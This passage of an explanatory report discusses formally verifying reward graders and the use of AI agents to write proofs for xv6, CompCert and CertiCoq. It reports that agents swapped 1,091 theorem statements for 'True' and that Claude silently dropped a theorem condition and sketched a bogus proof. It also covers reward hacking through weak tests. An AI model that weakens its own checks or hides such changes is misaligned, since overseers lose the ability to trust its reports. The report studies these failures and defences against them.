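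The direction of these effects was more consistent than their size. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency grader always produced a lower true score than the exact reward, and the loss was clear in seven. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers couldn't explain why they were smaller. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. When they trained on real public policies, the task was too easy to show any measurable harm.

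They recommend testing before training how a grader ranks sample answers. The test doesn't require the model that will be trained, but it needs pairs of answers whose true order is known. A program can supply these for a small access policy, while for most tasks people have to judge which answer is better.

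## Can AI write the missing proofs, and would they be worth the cost?

A developer with a good specification has to pay for a proof that the grader meets it. For seL4, the proof and its tools took about 20 person-years. AI agents can now write most of a proof like this, which has cut the cost sharply, but someone still has to check that they proved the right statement.

Two companies have published accounts of their own work with AI and proofs. Neither is neutral, since Runtime Verification sells verification and Category Labs is recruiting people to do it.

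*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes Runtime Verification's work on a Linux parser that reads the descriptions video devices send to a computer. The parser had two serious memory errors, one in 2008 and one in 2024. The team rewrote it in safe Rust, ran both versions on the same inputs, and translated the Rust into Lean, with language models helping at every step. After the team fixed one mismatch, the C and Rust versions agreed in all 54,019 runs.

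The real defect was in a buffer-size calculation that could overflow and give a result that was far too small, or even zero. Both versions agreed on this value. Someone else had reported the defect ten days earlier, and Klaus's team helped to prepare the fix. The Lean proof addresses a different danger, the one behind the 2024 error, by showing that the new parser never counts fewer items than it writes. A fuller theorem, that the parser never stops with an error on valid input, was still unfinished in August 2026.

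Category Labs develops the blockchain Monad. Its main theorem states that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. In July 2025, proving this by hand for a model of the design took four person-weeks. The company now expects agents could cut the effort to less than one person-week, though it hasn't measured the saving.

In June 2026, Category Labs tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could find four known bugs by reviewing the design or the code. Claude found one and missed three. The company then gave it a formal specification of the faulty function for one of the missed bugs. Claude first sketched a bogus proof, but found the bug when asked for a counterexample. Category Labs now asks for counterexamples before proofs, because agents may spend days trying to prove something false.

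The comparison favours proof, because formal verification had already found three of the four bugs (the fourth had crashed a test machine). Claude also found a bug in a function that nobody had verified. The company says its sample is too small for firm conclusions. Newer models also found some bugs that their predecessors had found only with the help of a proof.

### An operating system and two compilers

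In a much larger result, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports using Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system not designed for verification. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used agents to move the verified core of the C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude write a proof for one pass of another compiler, CertiCoq, using a similar human-written proof as a template.

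| Project | Starting point | Length of the result | Time | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, no proof | 1.27 million lines written by agents | 102 days | 6,058 prompts from two researchers |
| CompCert4Lean | 149,000 lines of Rocq, including proofs | 392,000 lines of Lean, including the compiler | About six weeks | 1,071 messages from one expert |
| CertiCoq pass | A 5,300-line proof of a related pass | 7,800 lines of proof | About 96 hours | Guidance and review, hours not recorded |

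The xv6 project cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. It took at most about seven person-months, assuming both researchers worked on it full-time. The proof applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers several processor cores running at once, which seL4's proofs do not.

The work exposed ten bugs in the xv6 operating system's kernel and one in its search program, grep. One bug could make xv6 run leftover instructions from an earlier program after loading a new one, because xv6 didn't clear the processor's instruction cache. On a grading machine, this could mix code from two submissions. Adding the missing instruction to clear the cache fixed the bug. seL4's proofs assume that its cache management is correct.

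Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project is still not directly comparable to seL4. They are experts who could build on an existing logic for concurrent programs and an official formal model of the RISC-V processor. They did not prove that one program cannot learn another's data, so their theorem would not show that hidden tests stay secret. The agents also needed a lot of direction. They were good at completing proofs but bad at inventing the abstractions that made the proofs manageable. Several times they worked for days without making progress, until the researchers discarded the work and set a more precise goal.

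Agents can also extend verified software. After the move to Lean, GPT-6-astra spent 24 hours of active work on CompCert's optimisations. It added three, with proofs, and kept the compiler's correctness theorem. Across 29 test programs, the compiled code took 11.7% less time to run than the original CompCert's, but compilation took about twice as long. Verified compilers have tended to offer few optimisations because each needs its own proof, so agents that can write these proofs could make such compilers more attractive.

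The published AI results for seL4 itself are narrower. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. People had already written and proved those theorems, so the AI did not have to decide which theorems were needed, which is a large part of the work.

### Why someone must still read the statement

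A proof kernel catches an agent's invalid steps but not a valid proof of the wrong statement, and agents that get stuck sometimes produce one. Suppose an agent has to prove this about the calendar grader:

if score = 1, then every test passed

If the proof is difficult, the agent might add a condition:

if score = 1 and every test passed, then every test passed

The second statement is true of any grader, including one that gives every answer a 1.

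Something similar happened in all three projects. In the first audit of CompCert4Lean, Wang and colleagues found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. The code had compiled without errors. Claude removed a condition from one of Paraskevopoulou's theorems when it couldn't prove the original, and didn't report the change. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later proof needed the missing condition.

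In the xv6 project, the theorem about crash recovery was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every restart, which left nothing to recover. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it. They found out when they asked whether all the work was finished.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced this risk by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, so it was clear which files agents should leave alone. They also combined all the results into one theorem about what the whole system can print on its console. If an agent gets an intermediate specification wrong in a way that matters, the final proof fails. People therefore need to read only the final theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. These take up 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the processor model, compared with more than a million lines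 of proof.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes the same division of labour in a project that extended from application code to a processor design. Its author directed a group of agents for five weeks. People focused on the statements and designs, and no person reviewed any of the proofs.

Agents can do some of the reading. In CompCert4Lean, reviewing and repairing the definitions used about 59% of the recorded tokens, far more than writing the proofs. Wang and colleagues also compiled about 18,800 programs with the old and new versions of the compiler and found identical intermediate code at every stage they compared. Such tests can reveal mistakes in translating the compiler, but not in translating the theorems about it. A new grader also has no verified predecessor to compare with, so people need to read its specification more closely.

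### When the code changes every week

A proof applies to one version of a program. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, calls maintenance one of the biggest costs of formal proofs. For example, Category Labs' proof about running transactions in parallel does not account for any changes to the company's code since February 2025.

The xv6 project was a severe test of maintenance, because even a small edit to the source can move instructions throughout the compiled program and break proofs that mention their addresses. The researchers adopted a new version of xv6 26 times, or about once every four days. The median of the 25 updates they could measure took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code added a check that required a change to the specification. The 25 updates used 1.8% of the project's agent time.

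Weekly changes to a small grader are therefore no longer a good reason to leave it unverified. A full check of the xv6 proofs takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so a team could run one before each release. If a change only rearranges the code, an agent can repair the proof and nobody has to read anything new, but someone has to read the new specification when a change alters which answers deserve a reward.

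Good design can avoid some proof repairs. At the 2025 seL4 Summit, Gerwin Klein reported that the share of Arm platforms with a verified version of seL4 had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. The proofs also held for one newly added platform without work by proof engineers. A reward pipeline could benefit similarly if its developers kept settings that change often, such as the list of tasks, outside the verified code.

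A whole training framework would still be hard to verify, because its Python and GPU software has no foundation like the processor model that the xv6 researchers started with. Agents could help build one, but people would have to check that it was accurate.

### Does a proof last against a stronger attacker?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a research programme that aims to prove that AI systems meet a safety specification within a formal model of the world. Its supporters hold that only a proof can withstand a stronger attacker. Reviewers may miss flaws that a more capable model later finds, whereas a valid proof covers every input. The record of seL4 and the bugs that Claude missed in Category Labs' trials support this view. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) adds the practical point that coding agents produce code faster than people can review it.

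Critics reply that a stronger attacker will look for false assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found some in their own work when they ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor. The results differed from their formal model in 35 ways. Some differences didn't affect xv6, but the model had wrongly assumed that the disk handles requests in order. The official RISC-V model also contained an error that could restore access to memory after another core had withdrawn it. The researchers corrected both problems and repaired the proofs.

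*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), which is mainly about AI-written mathematics, makes the broader objection that automatic checking "merely shifts the trust bottleneck to complex software pipelines". It cites the soundness bugs found in Lean in 2026. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a proof by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that program verification lacks this process.

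In the xv6 project, an agent moving the proofs to Lean found that the tool that translates the processor model into Lean handled "and" and "or" incorrectly. The project removed the compiler, assembler and linker from the trusted computing base, but it now relies on other software instead. People can check much of that software by running the same proof through a second system, which is how the agent found this bug.

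DeMillo and Lipton also complain that an unreadable proof conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. That may be a loss for mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true, but it matters much less for a grader, whose users mainly need to know whether the theorem holds.

### Can a real system be specified?

Another objection is that real systems are too complicated to specify. The head of the company Atalanta warned in a 2026 seL4 Summit keynote that a whole system may remain unpredictable even if every component behaves as proved. The objection is strongest for reward models, since nobody can write down a formal rule for what makes an answer helpful.

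The final xv6 theorem shows that people can specify some behaviour of a whole system. It covers the operating-system kernel, the file system and the user programs together, and states that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A similar theorem for a reward pipeline might state that the trainer receives a 1 only if the intended tests passed. It would not need to define good code, but it also would not show that the tests were good. The xv6 theorem has a similar limit, because it does not cover the output of commands outside its list.

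That gap matters because most known reward hacking exploits weak tests and leaked answers, not broken grading code. Writing a formal specification can expose poor rules, as when Category Labs found errors in a design before anyone had implemented it. But Category Labs was specifying one mechanism, while a training set with thousands of different tasks might need thousands of specifications. Agents that write them can also make the same mistakes as agents that write tests.

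### Isolating first and proving less

Some practitioners would put most of the effort into isolation. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, argued at the 2026 summit that the aim of security is to make an attack so expensive that attackers go elsewhere, and that wider use of existing tools matters more than stronger proofs. Zheng and colleagues' results for separate grading environments support the emphasis on isolation.

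The economic argument applies less well to a model in training than to a human attacker. The model can't choose an easier target outside its training environment, and it gets far more attempts at the targets inside. Making attacks harder still makes a first success less likely, but one easily exploited flaw in the isolation, such as a sandbox that never starts, can undo the benefit.

Isolation and proof also compete less for resources than they did when people had to write every proof by hand. A developer who isolates the grader and removes unnecessary code has already done much of the preparation for a proof, because there is less behaviour to specify. Agents can then write the proof for a few thousand dollars in subscriptions, if the xv6 figures carry over. Finding people who can tell whether the theorem is the right one is harder. Category Labs suggests that engineers learn enough Rocq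 or Lean to judge a formal statement, even if they never write a proof.
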